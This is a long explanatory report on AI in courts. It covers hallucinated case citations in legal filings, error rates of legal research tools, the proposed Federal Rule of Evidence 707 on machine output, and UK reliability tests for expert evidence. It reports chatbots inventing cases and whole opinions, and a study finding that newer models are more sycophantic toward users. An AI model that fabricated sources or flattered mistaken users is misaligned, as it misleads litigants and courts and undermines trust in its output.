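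She has been honest and careful, but the court should probably still exclude her opinion. She checked the material that went into the calculation but not the calculation itself. She cannot explain why $4.2 million is a better estimate than $3.6 million, which leaves the kind of gap between data and opinion that the Supreme Court criticised in *Joiner*. Handing over the prompts lets the other side repeat her request, but it does not explain why her estimate is better.

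Requiring every expert to reproduce a computer's work by hand would be too strict. Nobody could do that for TrueAllele, and DNA programs that sample at random can give slightly different ratios each time they run. Courts rely on validation studies of these programs instead.

The economist could try something similar, although nobody knows for certain what a company would have earned without a fire. She could take companies that had no fire, withhold their latest year of accounts from the chatbot, and see how closely it predicts the missing profits. With enough companies, this would give the court an error rate for at least part of the task.

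A simpler solution is to have the chatbot write the calculation as a spreadsheet. The economist can then check each formula, change the assumptions and defend the ones she keeps, and the other side's expert can do the same. The spreadsheet will give the same answer every time, and it no longer matters much whether she or the chatbot wrote the formulas. If she can do neither, the judge could exclude the $4.2 million figure and still let her explain what the accounts show.

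## Why do invented citations keep reaching the courts?

A small share of invented citations appear in expert reports, but most appear in legal arguments, where a lawyer or self-represented litigant cites a ruling that does not exist. Judges still find these mistakes more than three years after the first famous example, which is odd because anyone can look up a case in a minute or two.

### Why a fake case looks real

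A brief in an immigration appeal cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)". The citation gives the parties, the volume and page of the law report, the court and the year. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said in its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that no such case exists.

But the parts are consistent with each other. Merrick Garland was attorney general in 2022, so immigrants' appeals from that year carry his name, and volumes numbered around 30 in that series contain rulings from 2022. A language model trained on thousands of citations can get these details right by continuing the pattern. But the pattern does not determine which case starts on page 742, and the model will produce a page number whether or not it has learned the right one.

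The first high-profile example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited nonexistent cases, seven by the count in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), an opinion of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. One of the fakes, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", listed a real judge on its panel. When the airline and the court challenged the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the fakes.

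Castel attached the "Varghese" opinion to his ruling as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then imported its text, with links that led to other fake cases. They fixed this within days, but until then a lawyer could have found the fake opinion in the databases lawyers use to check citations.

### From draft to filing

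The lawyers in *LNU* had several chances to catch "Eduardo". Their firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments. Mike Sethi signed the brief, and he and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they did not normally vet the writers' citations. The firm prohibited AI and required the writers to check their own work, so the lawyers may have felt that they did not need to check it themselves. The government's lawyers did not flag the fakes when they answered the brief. Rounds noticed the problem only while preparing for oral argument.

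The same fake case appeared in another of the firm's briefs. Either an AI tool invented it twice, or somebody copied it from one brief to the other. Copying would be more worrying, because a citation from an old brief looks as if someone has already checked it.

Trust between firms causes similar failures. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a New York lawyer asked her local co-counsel to sign and file a document, and neither checked the cases it cited. The judge suspected that some lawyers take "the easy way hoping to meet economic and time goals". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that another lawyer, Jason Greaves, blamed "tight time constraints" for invented quotations in a motion he drafted with Claude.

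Some people may not realise that they are using AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

Asking a second chatbot to check the first is a weak safeguard. If neither looks up the citation, both rely on how plausible it seems, and a fake citation nearly always seems plausible.

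The leading UK judgment is *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). Regan (2025), in *The insider*, reports that a barrister in a case against a London council cited five fake authorities and could not explain to the court's satisfaction where they came from. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with her case alongside one in which a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) says the hearing was to decide whether to start contempt proceedings. The judges decided not to, but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They warned that future penalties could range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings, and that deliberately deceiving a court could lead to criminal prosecution.

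### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of these cases in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. He gathers them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes a few exceptions at his own discretion.

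The legal data company Vaquill analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 American entries. People without lawyers accounted for 885 (59 per cent) and lawyers for 587 (39 per cent). The rest involved experts, prosecutors and judges. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests one reason people without lawyers may be more vulnerable. They often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a legal misconception, and the model may build on the mistake instead of correcting it.

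Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The database also covers only cases in which someone caught the mistake and the court reported it, as UNC Law Library points out. In science, by contrast, researchers can check every reference in a large collection of papers without waiting for a complaint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references this way and estimated that scientists had published at least 146,932 hallucinated ones in 2025.

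Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 cases so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models. The fall may be real, but the latest figures are probably too low because older cases are still being added. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. In November it listed 2,217 from before October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older cases in about six weeks. Rulings also come long after the mistakes. The Ninth Circuit questioned Rounds in October 2025 but did not discipline him until June 2026.

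### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers usually have the software search a database of real cases and give the model the results. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), should make invented cases rarer.

The best-known test is by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who put legal questions to tools from Lexis and Westlaw in 2024 and had legal experts check the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it, even if the source was real. Common errors included presenting a losing party's argument as the court's ruling. The Ninth Circuit knew of no newer independent figures in June 2026, so these rates may not describe current products.

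Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) distinguishes the share of individual claims that are hallucinated from the share of answers with at least one such claim. If a share $c$ of claims is wrong and an answer makes $n$ independent claims, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

If 3 per cent of claims are wrong and each answer makes ten claims, 26 per cent of answers contain an error. A seller and a critic could therefore quote very different error rates for the same system.

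Two other studies tested general-purpose models. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned in their essays. The models had hallucinated 66.9 per cent of the precedents but only 14.8 per cent of the laws. One likely reason is that a well-known statute appears far more often in training text than any one ruling. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on 510 contracts. The models got the content wrong in 51 to 57 per cent of the clauses they had correctly detected. This suggests that a model can misread a document it has been given, although the study did not measure legal research.

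Newer models seem to have improved most at not inventing sources. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent works, but were more likely than older models to agree with users too readily. That tendency is bad for a person without a lawyer who starts from a mistaken idea of the law.

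### Do penalties and rules help?

Most fines are small. Vaquill found dollar amounts in 158 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Some lawyers have repeated their mistakes after a warning or fine. Heather Hersh, whom the Fifth Circuit fined $2,500 in *Fletcher*, had already faced sanctions from a judge who trusted that she had learned her lesson. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a judge fined each defence lawyer $3,000, then found more errors and wrote that the earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact" (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). These examples are weak evidence against fines in general, because a lawyer who learns from a fine does not appear in the database again.

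Courts have also considered honesty when setting penalties. The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mostly because they had called the invented citations typographical errors and denied using AI. The court said a prompt admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

Disqualification is harsher and can also hurt the client. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to Steptoe. She also imposed $8,000 in fines (Mealey's, *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI*, 2026) and cancelled the trial (404 Media, *Judge learns lawyers on both sides of case used AI*). Courts normally count on each side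 to find the other's mistakes, but that fails if neither side reads the cases. In an earlier case, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, the ABA Journal reports.

Some courts have considered making people certify that they checked AI-written text. The Fifth Circuit proposed such a rule but dropped it after many commenters said that existing rules require accurate filings. Florida's Supreme Court did adopt a requirement in May 2026, and filers there must now verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. A certificate might help people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. It will probably do less for lawyers, who already vouch for a filing by signing it. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer who filed fabricated quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the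 firm had trained more than 200 employees (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces errors. Charlotin's count fell after many sanctions, but models had also improved, and he attributes most of the fall to that improvement. Florida's new rule would allow a better test. Researchers could run automated citation checks on random samples of filings from before and after the change, both in Florida and in a state that kept its old rules. The checks would also provide an error rate, which the database cannot.

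### Cheap and costly checks

Automated checks work well on the simplest errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The tool flags citations it cannot find, but it cannot tell whether a real case supports the lawyer's point.

| What to check | An error of this kind | What catches it |
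|---|---|---|
| The case exists | "Eduardo v. Garland" | A database lookup |
| The quotation is real | 16 invented quotations in *Fletcher* | A text search of the source |
| The ruling still stands | Citing a ruling that a higher court has overturned | A citator, which tracks later treatment |
| The case supports the point | *Fletcher* brief said a ruling reversed sanctions that it had affirmed | A person who reads the case |

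Even the lookup needs some care. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the hallucination rate a checker reports depends on how complete its database is. Suppose 1 per cent of citations are fake and the database is missing 5 per cent of real cases. A checker that flags everything it cannot find will flag

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06,$$

or about 6 per cent of citations, and only about one flag in six will be a fake. That is still useful, because a person can look into a few flagged citations much faster than they can read every case.

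The same paper contains an error that a lookup would miss. It says that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations" in 17 to 33 per cent of responses, but those figures also include real sources that did not support the answer. The study exists and the numbers are right, so only someone who knows what the researchers counted would notice the error.

Lawyers who correct their briefs often fix only what is easy to check. In *LNU*, Sethi replaced "Eduardo" with a real case, *Udo v. Garland*, as support for using reports on conditions in an immigrant's home country. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to say that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. A keyword search would have found the phrase and made the citation look sound. In *Leiske*, the corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need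 a Fake Case*). In a Nevada lawsuit over brothels, the amended motion still relied on a nonexistent case and on a real one that did not address the point, as Masnick reports. In a New York foreclosure case, the defendant's lawyer admitted "a serious error" in his reply brief and then cited more fake cases (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*).

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore test whether a source justifies each claim, considering details such as the date and jurisdiction. This takes much more work than checking that the source exists. Likewise, in supervising AI research, a script can confirm that a cited paper or experiment log exists, but someone who understands the subject has to decide whether it supports the conclusion.

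Fake cases have been a useful warning of other problems. After "Eduardo" came to light, the judges in *LNU* examined the firm's reply brief and found that it cited two real cases on subjects neither discusses. If models stop inventing cases but keep misreading real ones, judges will have less reason to examine a brief closely.

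## Would Rule 707 cover AI output offered without an expert?

Rule 707 would cover it, but the rule is only a draft and may never take effect. It is aimed at witnesses such as an officer who runs a face search and reads out the top name without claiming any expertise. Rule 702 may not apply to that testimony, so the program may face less scrutiny when the witness knows less about it.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying this gap since 2023. The papers for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) set out the arguments, mostly in a memo by Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts.

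### How output gets past Rule 702

A prosecutor who offers a face match still has to authenticate it. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This showing only has to meet Rule 901's low bar, although the wording sounds like a test of reliability. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace the witness, and it establishes only that the output came from the computer.

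In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a mail theft case, a woman mailed an Apple AirTag (a small tracking device) to her home and followed it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tried it once on a letter to her brother. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

Authentication requirements kept out doubtful evidence in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case in New York. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted, and the defence argued that AI had probably helped to produce them. Prosecutors supported the spreadsheets only with a vaguely worded certificate, so the judge refused to admit them without more proof that they were accurate. Capra thinks depending on such rulings is risky, since the judge arguably used an authenticity rule to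 deal with a reliability problem.

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707 partly because it thinks the problem has rarely come up. Capra's examples give this some support. The AirTag is very different from a face match, and the judge in *Gogic* handled the evidence without a new rule. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see AI analysis in their cases. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from a tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that officers often testify only that they used a tool as their training required. Prosecutors would bear the new burden and defenders would benefit, so neither side is neutral. I think the shortage of reported rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because lawyers have little reason to raise an objection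 that no rule supports.

The department also argues that judges can already exclude unreliable output under other rules, but this argument is weaker. Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence when its risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. But courts generally measure that value by assuming that the jury will believe the evidence, so a face match would count as highly valuable even if nobody had tested the software. Rule 611(a) lets judges control how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence. Capra reviewed the rule's reported uses in 2021 and found 25 kinds, none of which involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

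### The text published in August 2025

The committee's first public draft, two sentences long, applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that was presented without an expert and would have counted as expert testimony if a person had given it. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

A court would apply Rule 707 by imagining a person giving the same information. Someone who compares two photographs and declares a scientific match is giving an expert opinion, so a match declared by software would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. Dashboard camera video would not have to meet it, because the camera only records what happened in front of it.

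The committee received 59 comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. At least one of the other two hardly discussed the draft. The committee's goal was less controversial than this split suggests, because many opponents wanted stricter treatment of AI. Among commenters who discussed timing, 24 thought a rule was necessary now and 12 thought it premature.

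Many critics thought the draft covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that "machine-generated" could cover anything from household appliances to phones and industrial equipment. Other lawyers worried that the rule would cover emails and their own letters to the committee. Capra replied that the imaginary-witness test excludes all of these, since printing an email involves no expert opinion.

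He is right about emails, but the boundary is less clear than he suggests. He called *Gafford* exactly the kind of case that can happen without the rule, even though an AirTag is an everyday device that millions of people trust. If the rule's drafter would apply it to a tracking tag, a lawyer can reasonably wonder whether it also covers a fetal heart monitor or a phone's location history.

The association also argued that Rule 702's requirements are hard to apply to AI, and several civil liberties groups wanted separate standards. They pointed out that Rule 702 does not mention training data. Capra answered that separate standards could admit a face match through an officer and exclude the same match through an expert, or the reverse. He also showed that five tests the Innocence Project had proposed for AI each fit under Rule 702. For example, whether the training data represents the people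 in the case is a question about sufficient facts or data. I find this persuasive, since judges already apply Rule 702 to subjects as different as tyres and toxicology.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, supported the rule's aim but thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. It wanted a higher standard than "more likely than not" for output offered without an expert, because the other side has nobody to cross-examine. But the draft would not have introduced the practice of offering output this way. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, replied to similar criticism that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Rejecting the draft as too lenient would therefore keep the existing rules, which are less strict.

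The foundation's point about cross-examination is still good, and some supporters of the rule shared the concern. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The College did not ask for broader text, but it welcomed the committee's plan to suggest that judges warn juries about evidence nobody can cross-examine.

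### What changed in May 2026

The committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one. Furman gives its text, which differs from the first draft in five main ways:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | "Machine-generated" evidence | Evidence produced by "artificial intelligence" |
| **Exemption** | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
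| **Standard** | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out Rule 702's four requirements |
| **Expert** | Only the committee's note discusses the need for one | Ordinarily required, with an exception |
| **Notice** | Only in the note | Required by the rule itself |

The hypothetical human witness test remains. The new exemption would cover evidence such as a distance from Google Maps, which courts already accept without proof.

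The change to "artificial intelligence" should ease concerns that the rule would cover emails, but it makes it unclear which ordinary programs the rule covers. The old wording was clumsy but did not raise that question. The redraft borrows its definition from a 2020 Act of Congress, under which AI makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The Justice Department uses a different definition. Roth worried that readers might take "AI" to mean only neural networks and leave out ordinary programs, such as those that analyse blood alcohol. It is not obvious which ordinary programs make "predictions", yet they can also be badly wrong, as New York's DNA program FST showed.

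The new requirement for an expert is mainly a response to critics who thought the first draft was too lenient. The ACLU argued that an officer cannot explain how a tool works, that nobody can cross-examine a document, and that the tool's seller probably wrote the document. It added that a generally accurate device may still fail in a particular case because someone forgot to calibrate or update it.

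Capra was reluctant to require an expert every time because experts are expensive and good independent tests might one day make them unnecessary. One commenter went further and proposed AI that verifies itself, although he was developing such a product. Under the compromise, the party offering the output must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies that show a low error rate.

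The exception will probably be hard to use, for the reason the ACLU gave. Suppose independent researchers have tested a face recognition program on thousands of photographs like the one in the case. Even if their study shows that the method is reliable, the redraft also requires proof that this officer used the same version, uploaded the right picture and left the settings alone. Somebody who knows the details of the search will still have to provide that proof.

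Even with the presumption, the expert might appear only at a hearing before trial. If the judge is satisfied, the jury could still see the printout with no expert to question about it. The committee's note suggests a warning that machines make mistakes and that the other side can call its own expert, but many criminal defendants cannot afford one. Roth read the word "provide" as allowing a written statement in place of live testimony. The strictest of the three redrafts would have required an expert at trial as well as at the hearing, which Capra said would effectively duplicate Rule 702.

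A prosecutor who has already paid an expert to prepare for the hearing will usually want the jury to hear from the expert. Capra hopes for this result, and compares the rule to a road sign reading "Go Back", meaning back to Rule 702.

The Justice Department feared that, under Rule 707, an expert who uses AI might need a second expert to vouch for the software. Rule 702 can already have that effect. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a patent dispute in Delaware, a judge rejected part of a damages expert's analysis because he could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the patents. The department also predicted that parties would fight strategically over a popular tool, since one ruling could influence many later cases. That is likely, but courts have already held dozens of such hearings on TrueAllele without Rule 707.

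The notice requirement, which the department had asked for, makes a party tell the other side about AI evidence early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not learn until trial that the evidence is needed. The redraft does not settle trade-secret disputes, which the committee regards as a matter for the civil and criminal rules. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, who jointly supported the rule, argue that a party should not be able to use AI evidence while stopping its opponent from examining the system. They would usually allow that examination under a protective order, much as the New Jersey court did in *Pickett*.

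### Five checks, and systems nobody can explain

The draft note lists five things that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
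- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

The last two came from Roth. The third closely follows a comment from a lawyer, Robert Thies.

The first two matter because an average error rate can hide a bad one. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of different-person pairs in a group that makes up 90 per cent of the test, and 2 per cent in the remaining group. Its overall rate is

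$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029,$$

or 0.29 per cent. If the suspect belongs to the smaller group, the rate that matters is 2 per cent, about seven times higher than the one in the brochure.

The fourth check requires more of developers than the Sixth Circuit did in *Gissantaner*. But a judge would only have to consider the five checks, so a system could presumably do badly on one and still pass. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defence lawyers, also objected that a committee note cannot make up for a permissive rule.

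Systems that nobody can explain get separate treatment. The committee thinks a system can become unexplainable because the machine "has developed the ability to program itself". Judges should then usually find that the proponent has not proved the method reliable. The proponent can still prove reliability by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, perhaps through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

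This description makes an ordinary situation sound unusual. A face recognition network can be hard to explain without programming itself, because even its developers cannot say what each learned value contributes to a score. Nearly every modern system for comparing faces or voices would therefore start with the presumption against it, and whether its output was admitted would depend on the validation studies.

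Some lawyers would exclude opaque AI output even if studies supported it. In an extract that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules circulated, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a judge must be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion, which rules out neural networks. They describe a program that identified horse pictures correctly only because it detected a copyright tag that appeared on no other pictures.

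The example is worrying, but testing the program on horses without the tag would also have exposed the problem. This is a reason for courts to prefer tests that resemble the case at hand, which is the second check on the list. A true explanation would help too, but a court would need separate evidence that a model's own account of its reasoning is true.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney disagree and would accept good testing in place of an explanation. They borrow an example from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in a well-maintained one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. Most people would choose the second, although by the $3/n$ rule 100 safe flights are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3 per cent,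 which no airline would tolerate. Testing can replace an explanation only if there is enough of it, and Feigenson and Carney thought in 2025 that nobody had yet published adequate tests of generative AI for court use.

### Where the rule stands

The redraft differs so much from the published text that it would need a new round of public comment. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult AI specialists and trial lawyers before any new round. It scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston (PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026)). The planned symposium would consider whether the rule was necessary and how to word it, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

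It is still unclear what the committee decided in Boston, but the rule's prospects are poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cites the burden on lawyers, rulemaking's slow pace relative to the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

Rule 707 is not in force. Capra had calculated that a new draft would take effect in December 2028 if the committee published it in 2026. Furman accepted in May that waiting for the autumn meeting would delay the rule by another year, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest realistic date.

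Until then, a lawyer who wants to keep out an officer's face match might do best to rely on Rule 701's limits on opinions from ordinary witnesses. The prosecutor would probably answer that the officer is only reporting what appeared on the screen. Nobody can be sure which argument a given judge will accept, which is a major reason to adopt a rule.

### Other ways to close the gap

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then let the hearsay exceptions determine which of them a jury may hear. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, it would normally be hearsay.

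Treating AI output as hearsay has advantages. Judges apply the hearsay rule constantly, and they would exclude AI output by default without having to decide whether a chatbot's remark resembles expert testimony. The rule would also cover casual uses of AI that no one thinks of as forensic science.

The difficulty is in the hearsay exceptions, many of which rest on assumptions about people. One admits remarks made in the shock of an event, on the theory that a startled person has no time to invent a story, and that reasoning does not apply to software. Another admits routine business records unless they appear untrustworthy. A police force that logs every face search might try to use this exception, which does not require an error rate. Bellin thinks the hearsay framework suits AI surprisingly well, but courts would probably have to add questions like Rule 702's to make it work.

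Thomas Allman, a lawyer who testified at one of the committee's hearings, would amend Rule 901(b)(9) to require specific proof of how the AI reached its conclusion. Capra objects that authentication has too low a standard of proof and that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability. On the second point, the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried likewise argues that 901(b)(9) does not belong among the authentication rules at all. An amendment could raise the standard of proof for this provision, but the result would be much like Rule 707 in a less suitable place.

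Roth's preferred change is to have the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions", a phrase that would include analysis by ordinary software as well as AI. The committee had already rejected "computer-generated" in 2025. Her wording still seems better than either official draft because it describes what the program does and would not need updating whenever the meaning of "AI" changes.

Three lawyers named Redgrave proposed the most restrictive alternative. It would ban AI output as expert testimony unless a human expert relied on it, but would admit it as "ordinary fact evidence". Roth replied that the ban could cover a digital thermometer's readings and that the exception could admit nearly everything else.

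The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to Bellin. New York's *Weber* ruling goes further than Rule 707 in requiring disclosure and a *Frye* hearing even when an expert presents the AI evidence, but it comes from a single trial-level court. Many states model their rules on the federal ones, so shelving Rule 707 would leave them without an obvious text to copy.

### Fabricated recordings

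The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for recordings made with generative AI and offered as real. Rule 707 would not help with these, because the party offering a deepfake does not admit that software produced it.

Under the draft, a party who calls a video fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the party offering the video must convince the judge that it is more likely genuine than not. That would be a considerable change from current practice, in which a witness who recognises the people in a video can usually authenticate it, although a good deepfake would also contain recognisable people.

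The Justice Department asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at where a file came from, such as the device that held it or the genuine files stored beside it. Furman had the opposite concern, that a defendant might trigger the inquiry just by swearing he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that a simple claim of fakery would not be enough.

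The committee has seen few cases, so it has not proposed the rule. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 45 per cent replied. Only 15 of the 931 respondents had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Even so, a narrow majority of those who had never dealt with one wanted the rules amended. The survey counts challenges, so it does not measure how many fakes went unnoticed. In May, the committee planned to finish the wording and keep it ready in case the problem grows.

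## How do UK courts test AI-assisted expert evidence?

The United Kingdom has three legal systems, and none has a statutory test like Rule 702. England and Wales share one, in which criminal judges rely on case law and an official list of factors. Civil cases there seldom have a jury, so the judge can admit a doubtful opinion and then decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose a kidnapper leaves a 15-second ransom demand by voicemail, and police have a two-hour recorded interview with a suspect. An analyst runs both recordings through a neural network that converts each voice into a list of numbers. The program reports a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of the same speaker. Its supplier tested it on 200 volunteers who read aloud into good microphones. The prosecution wants the analyst to present the result to the jury.

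### From ear prints to a reliability test

Under the basic English test, from *R v Turner* (1975), an expert must offer information that is probably outside the court's own knowledge and must be competent to give it. In that case, a man who had killed his girlfriend wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he was likely to have been provoked. The Court of Appeal refused because jurors do not need a psychiatrist to tell them how ordinary people react to stress. The voice analyst would easily meet both requirements.

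The law put much less emphasis on reliability. Judges often treated it as a question of how much weight to give evidence rather than whether to admit it, and an Open University law course says that this let in pseudoscience. Its example is *R v Dallagher*, a murder case in which the prosecution relied partly on ear prints. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, but it did not rule ear prints inadmissible. The prosecution dropped the case after DNA evidence cleared Dallagher.

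In 2011 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed a statutory test for expert evidence in criminal cases, similar to Rule 702. An expert's opinion would have to rest on sound principles, techniques and assumptions, apply them properly to the facts, and follow logically from them. The government declined to legislate and instead, as *‘A new and more rigorous approach’ to expert evidence* recounts, asked the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to make sure courts received more information about reliability. The Commission's factors then went into a practice direction, a set of instructions from senior judges on how to run cases.

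The practice direction cited a precedent, *R v Dlugosz* (2013), because practice directions cannot change the law of evidence. In that case, the Court of Appeal said that expert evidence must be "sufficiently reliable to be admitted". The threshold was modest, since the court let scientists give opinions on tiny mixed DNA samples even though they could not calculate statistics for them. The direction did not list sufficient reliability as a condition of admissibility until May 2023, according to Morgan in *Criminal Procedure Rules*.

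### Nine factors and a ransom call

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2024) suggest nine factors for judging reliability:

| Factor | Applied to the ransom call |
|---|---|
| Extent and quality of the data | The interview is long enough, but the voicemail is only 15 seconds |
| Validity of the method | Tests on people reading into microphones say little about threats made by phone |
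| How safe the inference is | The analyst must explain that 500 is not the odds that the suspect made the call |
| Precision and uncertainty | The report needs error rates for short phone recordings |
| Review by others | Independent published tests would help more than the supplier's own |
| Reliance on matters outside the expert's field | A phonetics expert may know little about how developers trained the network |
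| Completeness of the information | The analyst should know if the caller had a cold or was disguising his voice |
| Range of expert opinion | Other analysts might report a lower ratio or refuse to compare so short a call |
| Established practice | British analysts usually also listen and measure the sounds, so using only a program needs a reason |

The directions also tell judges to look out for specific flaws, including untested hypotheses and methods that do not suit the case.

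Most of the list resembles *Daubert*, but it covers the report's reasoning more fully. It also sets no threshold for admission, so a judge could find the comparison seriously deficient on the second and fourth factors and still admit it because it looks satisfactory on the others.

The supplier's test is weaker than it sounds. It can pair 200 volunteers in

$$\frac{200 \times 199}{2} = 19{,}900$$

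different ways, but those pairs reuse the same voices. If each volunteer appears only once, there are 100 independent pairs. With no false matches among them, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 3 per cent for the false positive rate. Even if the program found every true match, the likelihood ratio that these tests directly support would be about $1/0.03 \approx 33$, well short of 500. Reusing voices adds some information, so 33 is probably too pessimistic. But nobody should treat the supplier's figure as if it came from 19,900 separate tests.

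*Part 19 Expert Evidence*, from the Criminal Procedure Rules, requires experts to give objective and unbiased opinions within their field, and puts this duty above any obligation to whoever is paying them. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary of New Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023) gives adverse comments by judges as an example of what experts must disclose. An expert whose chatbot use is criticised by a judge could therefore have to disclose that criticism in later cases.

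### What laboratories must do first

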